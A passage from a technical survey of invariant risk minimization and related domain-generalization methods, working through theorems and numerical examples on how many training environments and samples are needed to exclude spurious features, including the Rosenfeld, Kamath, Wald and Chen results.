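| 20 | 0.2 | 80 | 1,600 |

Doubling E halves the samples needed from each environment but leaves the total unchanged. Doubling γ cuts both the samples per environment and the total to a quarter. Without raising γ, it would take 80 environments to reduce the requirement to 80 samples per environment.

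Zhou and colleagues conclude that the number of environments matters less than their diversity. Their theorem supports this only above a minimum number of environments, because it requires the smallest eigenvalue of F to be at least proportional to γ². With 16 or fewer environments, that eigenvalue is zero in this example, however large γ is. Above the minimum, E and γ rarely change independently, since adding an environment unlike the others often raises γ as well as E.

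### Experiments and a diagnostic

In their synthetic experiments, Zhou and colleagues used 20 features, four of them invariant, and usually four environments, far fewer than the 17 that the full-rank condition requires. But the task was easier than the one in the theorem, because the method only had to pick four features from a list, without considering combinations of them. A listed feature can be identified as spurious if it changes between any two environments.

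Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the proportion of selected features that were invariant from 20%, the level expected from random selection, to 100%. Raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. The first gain is larger, but the comparison is uneven because, by the formula for n*, a sixfold increase in γ should have the same effect as 36 times as much data, and the sample size grew only tenfold.

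The real datasets were Colored MNIST, CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the shortcut) and Waterbirds (type of bird, with the background as the shortcut). The table gives accuracy in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | ERM, low diversity | ERM, high diversity | IRM, low diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54% | 76% | 61% | 84% |
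| CelebA | 76% | 89% | 82% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 84% | 74% | 86% |

This is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. ERM ignores environment labels, so it cannot learn by comparing environments, yet it gained about as much as IRM or more. For CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" meant lowering the bias shared by the environments from 0.9 to 0, which makes the shortcut less useful to any method. IRM's lead over ERM shrank from six points to one on CelebA and from six to two on Waterbirds. On Colored MNIST the lead grew from seven points to eight, but the theory does not predict the initial seven, because the colour shortcut was equally strong in all training environments.

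Zhou and colleagues also propose a diagnostic to run before any invariance training. They train an ordinary ERM model and compute the correlation between each feature in its last hidden layer and the target in every environment. The diagnostic is the median, across features, of the gap between the highest and lowest correlation. If this gap is small, they recommend collecting more varied environments before collecting more samples. The median gap rose from 0.12 to 0.45 between the two Colored MNIST settings, from 0.18 to 0.38 on CelebA and from 0.22 to 0.42 on Waterbirds.

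These are only six settings, and the diagnostic, like γ, does not account for combinations of features. Because it is a median, it can also miss a shortcut that only a minority of features carry, or fail to show that a few shortcuts never vary. With little data, chance differences inflate it. It is uninformative once IRM training has begun. On Colored MNIST it fell from 0.040 to 0.011 during training while worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to 84%, probably because the network was discarding colour.

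### When the answer exists but is hard to find

Even with diverse environments and enough data, finding the invariant features may take too long. Zhou and colleagues prove this under an assumption about sparse recovery, a problem in which a target Y depends on many inputs Z only through one hidden combination v·Z, and v has few non-zero entries. They assume that an exhaustive search can find v from a moderate number of samples, but that no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem can find even a rough approximation of v.

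The proof then turns the sparse-recovery problem into an invariance problem. Each environment supplies fresh samples of Z and Y and one spurious feature, W = μ_e·Y + noise. The invariant feature, v·Z, is the only one that maximizes a score combining predictive power with stability between environments. An efficient algorithm for finding v·Z would also solve the sparse-recovery problem, which the assumption rules out. Two environments are enough for the construction, and γ does not have to be small.

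In this construction, W is easy to spot because its covariance with Y changes. Finding v among inputs that have the same distribution in every environment is hard, and would be just as hard without W. The theorem therefore shows that multiple environments need not make a hard learning problem easier, but it does not show that spurious features make the problem hard. The assumption is also strong. Zhou and colleagues do not derive it from a better-known conjecture, and they show that some simple versions of sparse recovery are easy.

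Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. They show that even when a learner knows the exact covariances in two environments, deciding whether any set of inputs has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both is NP-hard. This means no efficient algorithm can solve the problem in general if P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture which implies that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no efficient algorithm. The proof translates logical formulas into covariances. Each clause of a formula becomes seven inputs, one for each way of making the clause true, and inputs that represent contradictory choices conflict in the second environment. An invariant set exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

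Here the search for invariance is the hard part, and it remains hard even if there is only one invariant set and the predictions from all other sets differ clearly between the environments.

Both theorems are about worst cases, and extra structure can remove the difficulty. If the invariant inputs are uncorrelated with each other in every environment, Gu and colleagues can test the d inputs one at a time instead of searching 2^d subsets. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds are tractable because their shortcuts are simple and vary strongly.

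On deliberately difficult synthetic data, the exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best efficient method. It has only 4,845 subsets to try when four of 20 features are invariant, but would have about 10⁴² if 40 of 200 were.

### Trading environments against samples

In the formula for n*, more samples can make up for fewer environments only once F has full rank. Ahuja and colleagues have separate requirements for the number of samples and the number of environments. In their theorem, if the target is a polynomial of degree p in the hidden causes, the number of environments grows as the number of inputs to the power p, so a quadratic relation with ten inputs requires on the order of 100 environments. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) also bounds the error on unseen environments with separate terms for the number of environments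 and the number of examples in each.

Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes that each environment needs a fixed minimum number of samples plus an amount proportional to 1/E, where E is the number of environments. With the paper's illustrative values and a tolerated error of 0.1, the formula gives 142 samples per environment for ten environments, 59 for 100, and never fewer than 50.

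The theorem behind this formula is about ERM, and it cannot hold in general. If two environments label the same inputs in opposite ways, any single classifier is wrong half the time on average, but the theorem's bound on its excess training error still goes to zero as the number of samples grows. The proof assumes that one classifier trained on pooled data fits at least as well as classifiers trained separately for each environment, when in fact it fits at most as well. The floor is therefore unproven for environments that disagree, which is the case that matters for spurious features.

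In experiments, more environments usually help. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) compares training on one, two, three and six environments from image collections such as PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The gap between the error on an unseen environment and the training error generally shrank as the number of environments grew. It fluctuated when the unseen environment was photographs, and in another collection it changed little when the unseen environment was clip art. The six environments came from mixing the feature statistics of pairs of real ones, so they added variety without any new source of data. The gap is an imperfect measure because it also shrinks if the training error rises.

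## Can a nonlinear model pass every training environment and still rely on spurious features?

A nonlinear model can rely on spurious features and still come so close to passing every training environment that the difference is too small to detect. With linear featurizers, IRM drops every spurious feature once the environments sufficiently outnumber the spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues show in Theorem 6.1 that nonlinear featurizers have no such threshold. For any number of training environments, they construct a predictor that nearly always agrees with the optimal invariant predictor on the training data but behaves like ERM in environments that differ enough from the training ones.

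### Building the predictor

The theorem uses the same Gaussian model as the linear case, with spurious means μ_e and −μ_e for the two classes. The spurious variance is 1 here, though the full theorem allows other values. Neither the mixing of the features nor the featurizer has to be linear any more, so the featurizer can first undo the mixing and then follow these steps:

1. In the space of spurious features, draw a ball of radius √(ε·d_s) around each training mean μ_e and another around −μ_e. The number ε can be anything above 1.
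2. If the spurious features of an input fall inside one of the balls, output the invariant features and replace the spurious ones with zeros.
3. If they fall outside all the balls, output all the features.
4. In both cases, apply the same final predictor, with the weights that ERM would choose.

Inside the balls, ERM's weights on the spurious features are multiplied by zero, so they have no effect. In the cow example, such a classifier would use the animal's shape when the landscape resembles one from the training countries, and would also use the landscape everywhere else.

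The balls can be small and still contain almost all the training data because, in high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian examples lie at about the same distance from their mean. If d_s = 1,000, the squared distance is a sum of 1,000 squared noise terms that average 1, so nearly every example lies about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from its mean. With ε = 1.5, the ball has a radius of 38.7, so it contains nearly all of these examples. If the means of two environments are at right angles and each has length √1,000, an example from the first typically lies 54.8 from the mean of the second, well outside the second environment's ball.

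### The four claims, with numbers

The first two claims are about the training data. The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_s · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

which for d_s = 1,000 and ε = 1.5 is exp(−31.25), or 3 in 10¹⁴. On the rest, the output is exactly that of the optimal invariant predictor. It would take about 4 × 10¹³ training examples to expect even one that could reveal the difference.

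The IRM penalty is also tiny, because only the data outside the balls contribute to it. It is at most on the order of p² times a factor that grows with d_s and with the squared length of the means. For means of length √1,000, this is around 10⁻²³. The penalty isn't exactly zero, because some Gaussian data always fall outside the balls, so the predictor would still violate the exact IRM constraint. But the theorem is about the penalized version, which people can train in practice. In that version, using the spurious features outside the balls can lower the training error by an amount proportional to p, while the penalty is proportional to p². The constructed predictor can therefore score better than the optimal invariant predictor unless λ is enormous.

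The third claim is about a new environment whose spurious mean is at least (√ε + δ)·√d_s away from every training mean and its mirror image. On all but a fraction q of the data from this environment, the predictor is identical to the ERM predictor, where

q = 2E/(√π·δ) · exp(−δ²)

For E = 10 and δ = 3, the required distance is 133.6 and q is 0.0005.

The distance of 134 comes from a bound that is much looser than it has to be. The proof uses a variance of d_s for the new data along the line between two means, but the variance along any one line is 1. With the correct value, the same argument yields the same q at a distance of about 43. Two means drawn from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions are typically 45 apart, so when the means are drawn this way, an ordinary new environment is already far enough away.

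The fourth claim is that the predictor misclassifies more than 97% of the data (0.975 − q) if the new environment reverses the spurious correlations, meaning that its mean is a negative combination of the training means. This requires that ERM's spurious weights are reasonably predictive in every training environment, and that the reversed signal is strong enough to outweigh the invariant features. The new mean can't be the mirror image of a single training mean, since those data would fall inside a ball and the predictor would classify them by their invariant features. Suppose instead that the ten training means are at right angles to one another, each of length 31.6, and the new mean is the negative of their sum, shrunk to the same length. Examples from this environment lie about 49 from the nearest centre, outside all the balls, where the ERM weights predict the wrong class.

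These guarantees depend on having many spurious dimensions. With only ten and the same ε, the bound on p is 73%, which is not very informative. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the proof would work for any distribution that concentrates around its mean, not only Gaussians, and they extend the result to the alternatives to IRM that they studied.

### Why counting environments breaks down

Each training environment removes a degree of freedom from a linear featurizer, because the featurizer has to drop an exposed direction for all inputs. A nonlinear featurizer can drop the spurious features in one region and keep them in another. Each additional environment adds two balls to the region where the nonlinear featurizer has to drop them, and leaves the rest of the space unconstrained.

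The training environments would rule out their predictor if they approximately covered the space of possible environments, so that any future data would fall near some training data. This is a much stronger requirement than having d_s + 1 environments in general position. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that with such a cover, there would be little need for invariance methods, because both ERM and training that minimizes the error in the worst training environment could be expected to do just as well.

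Kamath and colleagues attribute the result to environments that barely overlap, which lets the featurizer memorize what the training environments look like. When environments do overlap, two can be enough. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, each environment is determined by a parameter θ, and the probability of each input and label is an analytic function of θ (one that can be written locally as a power series, such as a polynomial). Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments are then enough to identify every predictor that satisfies the full IRM constraint across the whole family. If the relation between some set of inputs and the label changes anywhere in the family, it will almost surely differ between two randomly chosen environments.

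The analytic condition is essential. Kamath and colleagues also describe a family in which only the second input's reliability changes over the first quarter of the range of θ, and only the first input's changes after that. Although the transition is continuous, the first input would look invariant even across infinitely many environments from the first quarter. When there are infinitely many possible inputs, as in the Gaussian model, their proof needs a continuous range of training environments instead of two.

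### Would training find such a predictor?

Theorem 6.1 shows that a bad predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. There are good reasons to doubt that it would. Trained networks tend to implement simpler functions than this predictor. With ten environments, a network would have to represent 20 balls in a 1,000-dimensional space and switch its behaviour at their surfaces, and this would bring a benefit on only 3 in 10¹⁴ training examples.

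Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to put a number on this objection. They treat a trained network as the solution to a compression problem, in which the total cost of a model is

bits to describe the model + N × average extra bits per label

for N training examples. A more complex model wins only when N is large enough for its better predictions to pay for its longer description. If it takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 20,000 examples. Now suppose that Rosenfeld and colleagues' predictor saves one bit on every example outside the balls. Each extra bit in its description then takes about 4 × 10¹³ examples to pay off. By this reckoning, training would practically never prefer it to the optimal invariant predictor.

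But the invariant predictor isn't the only simple alternative, and the training data contain almost no information about what a model should do outside the balls. The network's behaviour in new environments therefore depends on the inductive biases of the architecture and the optimizer, which don't reliably favour invariant features.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020) in which each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half alone predicted the label perfectly. Networks of various kinds relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their predictions. Larger models, regularization, adversarial training and ensembles made no difference. If the simpler half of the input is the spurious one, a network's preference for simplicity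 makes it more likely to rely on that half.

The preference also varies with the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent with an idealized version of the Muon optimizer on two-layer linear networks. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the components of the solution one at a time, strongest first, whereas the idealized Muon learns them all at the same speed. An argument that training avoids complicated solutions therefore has to specify the training method.

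### Too little data, then too much

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on a version of Colored MNIST in which the network must decide whether a digit is below or above five. Each image contains three clues. The digit's shape is invariant, and its colour is a simple spurious feature. The third clue is a watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a set of random patterns specific to the environment. A network that memorizes these patterns can infer the environment and predict the training labels better than from shape alone, but the patterns may be useless in a new environment.

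Networks were trained on datasets of different sizes, then tested for how much accuracy dropped when each clue was shuffled. In the comparison of colour and shape, networks relied on colour when data were scarce and switched to shape once there were enough. In the comparison of shape and watermark, they relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark at larger ones. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Larger sets of watermarks delayed the switch from shape to watermark, as the theory predicts.

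This supports the objection to Theorem 6.1 in part, since networks do not learn to recognize environments while doing so is difficult. But more data from the same environments eventually made the networks less robust, and this would happen much sooner if the environments had an easily learned, informative signature than it did in the 20-ball construction. The networks were trained without an invariance penalty, so the experiment measures what ordinary training favors. The theory also assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features, while real networks blend features and shift between them gradually.

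### Models that fit all their training data

Another reply to the existence objection concerns models that *interpolate*, meaning they classify every training example correctly, as large networks often do. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no interpolating linear classifier can be invariant, whatever method produced it.

Their setting has two environments and a single spurious direction. The inputs have d dimensions and the mean

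y·(μ_c + θ·μ_s)

where y is the label (+1 or −1), μ_c is the invariant signal, μ_s is the spurious signal, and θ differs between environments. The variances are equal, so with unlimited data two environments would be enough. Here, however, d is much larger than the number of examples. The robust error is the error for the worst value of θ between −1 and 1. Wald and colleagues show that for suitable signal strengths and a large enough d, three things hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

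- A two-stage method that does not interpolate has a robust error as close to zero as one likes.
- A simple average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, classifies all the training data correctly.
- Any learned classifier that separates the training data by a given margin, however small, has a robust error of at least 50%.

The third result holds because, in so many dimensions, any part of a learned classifier that isn't a weighted sum of the training examples has almost no effect on its predictions. To classify every example correctly by some margin, the weighted sum has to include substantial contributions from the examples of the first environment, where θ = 1, and each of these adds the spurious signal to the classifier. Invariant classifiers that fit all the training data exist in this setting, and μ_c is one, but no algorithm can reliably distinguish them from the other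 classifiers that fit equally well.

The two-stage method first trains a separate classifier for each environment on half of the data. It then uses the other half to choose two weights for combining the classifiers' outputs, so that positive examples have the same average score in both environments. The invariance constraint applies to these two weights instead of thousands, so the model can't satisfy it just by memorizing examples.

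Wald and colleagues also ran simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. In low dimensions, IRMv1 and four other invariance methods had clearly better robust accuracy than ERM. Beyond roughly 100 dimensions they began to interpolate, and their advantage shrank until IRMv1 was practically identical to ERM. IRMv1's penalty stops working because rescaling the predictions hardly changes the loss once the model classifies every example with high confidence. The penalty is then close to zero in every environment, whichever features the model uses.

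Results on Waterbirds followed the same pattern with a different penalty, which targeted the gap in false negative rates between the two backgrounds. The penalty narrowed the gap for models with few features but had no effect once models had about 1,000 features, the point where they started to fit all the training data. The two-stage method still reduced the gap, by 20% on average.

This failure affects every method that interpolates, so it doesn't require a contrived predictor. The theorem covers only linear classifiers and signal strengths chosen to make the problem hard. The failure comes from having too few examples per dimension, so enough data from the same two environments would remove it, unlike the failure in Theorem 6.1.

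### What gradient descent does with several environments

Gradient descent can also favour invariance without any penalty. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, study the recovery of a matrix from linear measurements, where one part of the matrix is the same in every environment and a spurious part varies. They prove that training with large steps recovers only the invariant part if each batch comes from a single environment. Training on mixed batches also recovers the average of the spurious part.

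Early in training, each step multiplies the spurious part of the weights by about 1 + ηs, where η is the step size and s is the strength of the spurious signal in that batch. Suppose s is 1 in one environment and −0.8 in the other. If training alternates between the environments with η = 0.9, every two steps multiply the spurious part by 1.9 × 0.28 ≈ 0.53, so it shrinks toward zero. With η = 0.01, the product is about 1.002, so it grows. If each batch mixes both environments equally, the spurious part grows at any step size because the average signal is positive.

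The conditions are demanding. The spurious signals must vary greatly relative to their average, barely interact with each other, and overlap little with the invariant part. With the theorem's constants, the spurious signal must reach more than 1,500 times the strength of the invariant one, although the small example suggests that the effect can occur at less extreme values. Practitioners also usually shuffle the data, which produces the mixed batches for which Xu and colleagues prove failure.

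For training with an explicit penalty, Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse where the weight on a shortcut settles. In their basic model this weight is a product of two trained parameters, w·θ, as in a small two-layer network. A penalty on the square of the product is of fourth order in the parameters. When both are close to zero, it is negligible compared with the benefit of using the shortcut, which is of second order. Such a penalty cannot stop the network from picking up the shortcut, and only limits how strongly the network uses it. The final weight is

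(|a| − μ)/(m + λγ)

where a measures how well the shortcut predicts the target, μ is the strength of weight decay (a standard penalty on large parameters), m is the curvature of the loss, and γ measures how much the shortcut varies between environments. With a = 0.5, μ = 0.1 and m = γ = 1, the weight is 0.4 without a penalty, 0.04 for λ = 9 and 0.004 for λ = 99. It never reaches zero. A penalty on w² would remove the same shortcut completely at λ = 2.4.

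Wang, He and Cui find that IRM's penalty starts at fourth order and has higher-order terms that can make the shortcut's weight rise and fall as λ increases. They observed this in their experiments, and the general distinction between the two kinds of penalty also held in standard nonlinear networks. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and overfits to a limited set of training environments. In practice, a model trained with IRM may therefore keep an ordinary shortcut at reduced strength, which is a much more mundane failure than the one in Theorem 6.1.

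### A failure that no number of environments can fix

IRMv1 is also a weaker test than full IRM, and a two-bit example from Kamath and colleagues shows how a non-invariant predictor can pass it. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, X₁, represents the shape of a digit in Colored MNIST, and the second, X₂, represents its colour. Each input equals Y unless its sign is flipped. The sign of X₁ is flipped with probability α = 0.1 in every environment, and the sign of X₂ with probability β, which is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. All four combinations of inputs occur in both environments, so the featurizer can't separate the environments the way it does in Theorem 6.1.

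Consider the rules w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ with squared loss. The linear version of IRM, which is the limit of IRMv1 for very large λ, accepts a rule if rescaling it would not lower the loss in any training environment. Write a = 1 − 2α = 0.8 and b = 1 − 2β, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The condition for each environment is

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂. If w₂ = 0, the solutions are the rule that always predicts zero and the invariant rule 0.8·X₁. Otherwise, w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625. The terms with b then cancel, leaving w₂² = 0.5 − 0.625² = 0.109, so w₂ is 0.331 or −0.331.

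Because b has dropped out, these two extra rules satisfy the condition for every possible β, so environments beyond the second add no information. The rule with w₂ = 0.331 also has a lower training loss than the invariant one, so the linear version of IRM selects it.

| Method | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
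| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear version relies on the spurious input more than ERM does. Raising λ in IRMv1 increases this reliance, because it moves the solution from the ERM row towards the last row. Adding environments changes the choice only if it changes the average β. If that average lies between about 0.29 and 0.71, the invariant rule has the lowest loss of the four.

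Full IRM rejects the bad rule because the final predictor can adjust each output value separately. When X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1, the rule outputs 0.29, but the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second, so no single correction suits both. When both inputs are +1, the rule outputs 0.96, which is slightly too high in both environments. If the only permitted adjustment is to multiply all outputs by one number, these opposite errors offset each other exactly.

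The extra solutions exist only if a² is above one half, which means α is below 0.146 or above 0.854. The original Colored MNIST experiment used α = 0.25, so the linear version of IRM finds the invariant rule there. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with neural networks, using 100 random settings of the training parameters for each method. With α = 0.25, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM. With α = 0.1, the two were about equal, whereas the exact solutions would do worse than ERM. The failure was easier to see in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

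Full IRM has a weakness of its own that more environments may not fix. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two inputs are invariant individually but not together, so IRM has to choose one. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09t, where t ranges from −1/6 to 1/3. If t is negative in every training environment, IRM picks the second input because its loss is lower there. In the worst environment, however, that input's loss approaches 0.5, which is no better than always predicting zero.

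## When does matching feature distributions make a few environments enough?

A few environments can be enough if the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment given the label, and the spurious features differ between environments in their variances or covariances, not only in their averages. In the best case, two environments are then enough for any number of spurious dimensions.

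IRM makes a weaker assumption than matching methods do: an animal of a given shape is equally likely to be a cow in every country. Matching methods require features to have the same distribution given the label in every environment, so that the cows of every country show the same mix of shapes. Chen and colleagues note that several popular algorithms rely on this requirement. One of them, CORAL, trains a network while penalizing differences between environments in the means and covariances of its features. Such algorithms did well in practice but lacked formal guarantees.

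The Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues already satisfies the stronger assumption, because its invariant features have the same mean and variance in every environment, but IRM does not use this property.

### Information that IRM does not use

In this example, one invariant feature, z_c, has mean 0.5 and variance 1, and there are two spurious features, z₁ and z₂. The spurious features have means (1, 0) and variances (1, 1) in the first environment, and means (0, 1) and variances (2, 2) in the second. All means are for the class +1, and the other class has the opposite signs.

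The combination z₁ + 2z₂ has mean 1 and variance 5 in the first environment, and mean 2 and variance 10 in the second. Its best coefficient, twice the mean divided by the variance, is 0.4 in both, so the combination satisfies the IRM constraint. The rule z_c + 0.4(z₁ + 2z₂) is 75% accurate in the first environment and 79% accurate in the second. Using z_c alone is only 69% accurate, so IRM selects the rule with the spurious features. In a new environment where the spurious features both have mean −1 and variance 1, that rule is only 30% accurate.

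The doubled variance gives the combination away, since the variance of an invariant feature cannot change under the stronger assumption.

### Subtracting two covariance matrices

A learner that sees only mixtures of the features can still exploit the change in variance. Suppose the three inputs are x₁ = z_c + z₁, x₂ = z_c + z₂ and x₃ = z₁ + z₂. The covariance matrices of the inputs within one class are then:

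| | First environment | Second environment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row for x₁ | 2, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Row for x₂ | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Row for x₃ | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 2 |

The invariant feature contributes the same amount to both matrices, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the contribution of the spurious features. The difference has eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, which are the changes in variance along three perpendicular directions. The direction with eigenvalue 0 is (1, 1, −1), and x₁ + x₂ − x₃ equals 2z_c, so the learner has found the invariant feature without observing it separately.

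This is the covariance version of invariant-feature subspace recovery, or ISR, which first appeared in Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*. In general, the difference of the two matrices is

(σ₁² − σ₂²)·BBᵀ

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the spurious variances in the two environments and B is the matrix that mixes the d_s spurious features into the inputs. Because BBᵀ has rank d_s, a single subtraction exposes every spurious dimension at once. The algorithm keeps the directions with eigenvalue zero and trains an ordinary classifier on them. It needs no condition on the spurious means.

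The version that uses averages would fail on the same data. The average inputs for class +1 in the two environments are (1.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1.5, 1), which differ only along (1, −1, 0). Removing that direction leaves two others, and a classifier trained on them can still use z₁ + z₂. A third environment would reveal the remaining spurious direction if its averages did not lie on the same line as the first two, which matches the count of d_s + 1.

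### Why the two-environment algorithm is brittle

Chen and colleagues independently developed a very similar two-environment algorithm, which they present in an appendix and call "extremely brittle". They object that it depends on the details of the data model and does not extend to other settings, whereas one can add a matching penalty to almost any neural network.

The small example shows how much the algorithm depends on the invariant variance staying fixed. If that variance rises from 1 to 1.1 in the second environment, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.13 instead of zero, and the recovered feature is about 2z_c − 0.07(z₁ + z₂), so the error is tolerable. But if it rises from 1 to 2.5, more than the spurious variances rise, the smallest eigenvalue belongs to x₁ − x₂, which equals z₁ − z₂. Because the algorithm keeps whatever changed least, it keeps this purely spurious feature.

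Sampling noise causes similar trouble when the spurious variances of the two environments are close. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues therefore use a more robust version that repeats the subtraction for many pairs of environments and averages the resulting subspaces, which requires more than two environments.

### Matching in rounds

Chen and colleagues' main algorithm, *iterative feature matching*, needs more environments than the subtraction, but far fewer than IRM when there are many spurious dimensions. Their model changes one part of the earlier Gaussian model. Instead of having a single variance, the spurious features in each environment have the covariance matrix

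Σ_e = (any fixed matrix of bounded size) + G_e·G_eᵀ

where the entries of G_e are independent random draws from a standard normal distribution. The fixed part can be as unhelpful as an adversary likes. The random part makes it very unlikely that the spurious features of different environments match by coincidence.

With d inputs, r of which would be enough to hold the invariant features, the algorithm works as follows:

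1. Divide the training environments into separate groups.
2. In the first group, find the largest set of perpendicular directions along which the inputs, given the label, have the same covariance matrix in every environment of the group. Discard everything else.
3. Repeat this on the remaining directions with the next group, and so on until only r directions are left.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on these r directions, using all the environments.

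Because step 2 looks for the *largest* set, the algorithm doesn't drop invariant features. These features match in every environment, so if one were missing, the algorithm could add it and get a larger set.

A rough count of equations shows why a few environments are enough for each round. Suppose a candidate set contains 32 of 64 spurious dimensions. The covariance matrix of 32 features has 528 distinct entries, and each environment after the first requires all of them to match. A 32-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space has 32 × 32 = 1,024 free parameters. Three environments give 1,056 equations, more than the number of free parameters, so a match would be a coincidence. A single spurious direction is much harder to exclude. It has 63 free parameters, but each environment after the first adds only one equation, because only one variance has to match. By the same count, ruling it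 out takes 65 environments.

If an algorithm matched all environments at once, a direction that happens to match in every group could survive. Chen and colleagues estimate that joint matching needs more than d/r environments, which is again linear in the number of dimensions. Working in rounds avoids this requirement because the algorithm fixes the first projection before it uses the second group. A direction that matches in every group may exist in the original space, but it is unlikely to lie in the part that the first round kept.

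Each round at least halves the number of spurious dimensions, so five rounds reduce 64 to at most 2, which a last group of three environments removes. The theorem doesn't specify how many environments the earlier groups need. If ten per group were enough, the total would be 53 for 64 spurious dimensions and 93 for 1,024, whereas a method that needs d_s + 1 environments would take 65 and 1,025. The advantage is therefore small unless there are many spurious dimensions.

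Chen and colleagues give the total as O(log d_s), with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially as d_s grows. This total is slightly too low, because the required group size contains further logarithmic factors, including one in d_s. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows r and can solve the matching problem exactly in each round.

### Why ERM and IRM still need a linear number

Chen and colleagues prove that even with the random covariances, ERM and IRM can fail with d_s environments or fewer.

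The argument for ERM bounds how much of a classifier's accuracy can come from the invariant features. Suppose all the variances are at least 1 and the invariant features have a signal of strength 0.25, enough for 60% accuracy. A linear classifier with 69% accuracy in every training environment must have a total signal of at least 0.5, so at least half comes from the spurious features. Reversing the spurious means then cancels or outweighs the invariant signal, and accuracy falls to 50% or less. With at most d_s environments and linearly independent means, some linear combination of the spurious features is positively correlated with the label in every environment, and ERM will use it if its signal is strong enough.

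The argument for IRM is geometric. A spurious direction with weights u passes the IRM constraint if its mean and its variance are equal in every training environment:

u·μ_e = uᵀΣ_e u

Each such equation describes an ellipsoid that passes through the origin. In the example above, the two ellipsoids are circles in the plane of u₁ and u₂. They cross at the origin, where no spurious feature is used, and two closed curves that cross once must cross again. Here the second crossing is at (0.2, 0.4), which corresponds to the direction z₁ + 2z₂. Chen and colleagues use differential topology to extend this to d_s ellipsoids in d_s dimensions. Their proof holds for any covariance matrices as long as the means are linearly independent, so the randomness of the covariances makes no difference to IRM.

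### More classes, and numerical targets

The k-class version of ISR, from the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, needs about d_s/k + 1 environments because it stacks the differences between average inputs from all classes. It then discards, for every class, the directions these differences span, since the learner will not know the class of a new example.

Regression has no classes, so the regression version compares the average of *all* inputs between environments, and it needs d_s + 1 environments. In its data model, the target is an exact linear function of the invariant features. The spurious features are also a linear function of the invariant features, but one that differs between environments. The method finds the invariant subspace without using the target, so any input direction whose average changes counts as spurious, even if it helps to predict the target.

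### Do the counts hold in experiments?

Wang and colleagues ran standard tests on simulated data with five invariant and five spurious dimensions, using two to ten training environments with 10,000 examples each and repeating every run with 50 random seeds. In a test where all variances are equal, both versions of ISR matched the best possible classifier once there were more than five environments, while IRM and the other methods needed more. When the spurious variances differed, the covariance version matched the best possible classifier with only two environments. In similar tests with up to seven classes, the multiclass version needed about three environments for three classes and two for five or more, as the formula predicts.

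Chen and colleagues simulated data with three invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, using 1,000 examples from each of three to 15 environments. Iterative matching had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments, and CORAL also did much better than ERM and IRM. Every run used fewer than half of the 33 environments that the linear count requires.

They also tested the idea on images by adding a row of 28 noise pixels to handwritten digits. In the 12 training environments, each digit had its own average noise pattern, and only the covariance of the noise changed between environments. In the test environments, the noise was unrelated to the digit. The full algorithm does not work here because its matching rounds do not use the label and would not select useful features. They therefore added CORAL's penalty to neural networks, either at the last layer or at several layers. The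 table gives the test accuracy.

| Layer widths | ERM | IRM | Matching at last layer | Each layer, separate groups | Each layer, all environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 59% | 59% | 69% | – | – |
| 128, 50, 24 | 56% | 56% | 65% | 76% | 78% |
| 24, 24, 24 | 62% | 62% | 67% | 71% | 70% |

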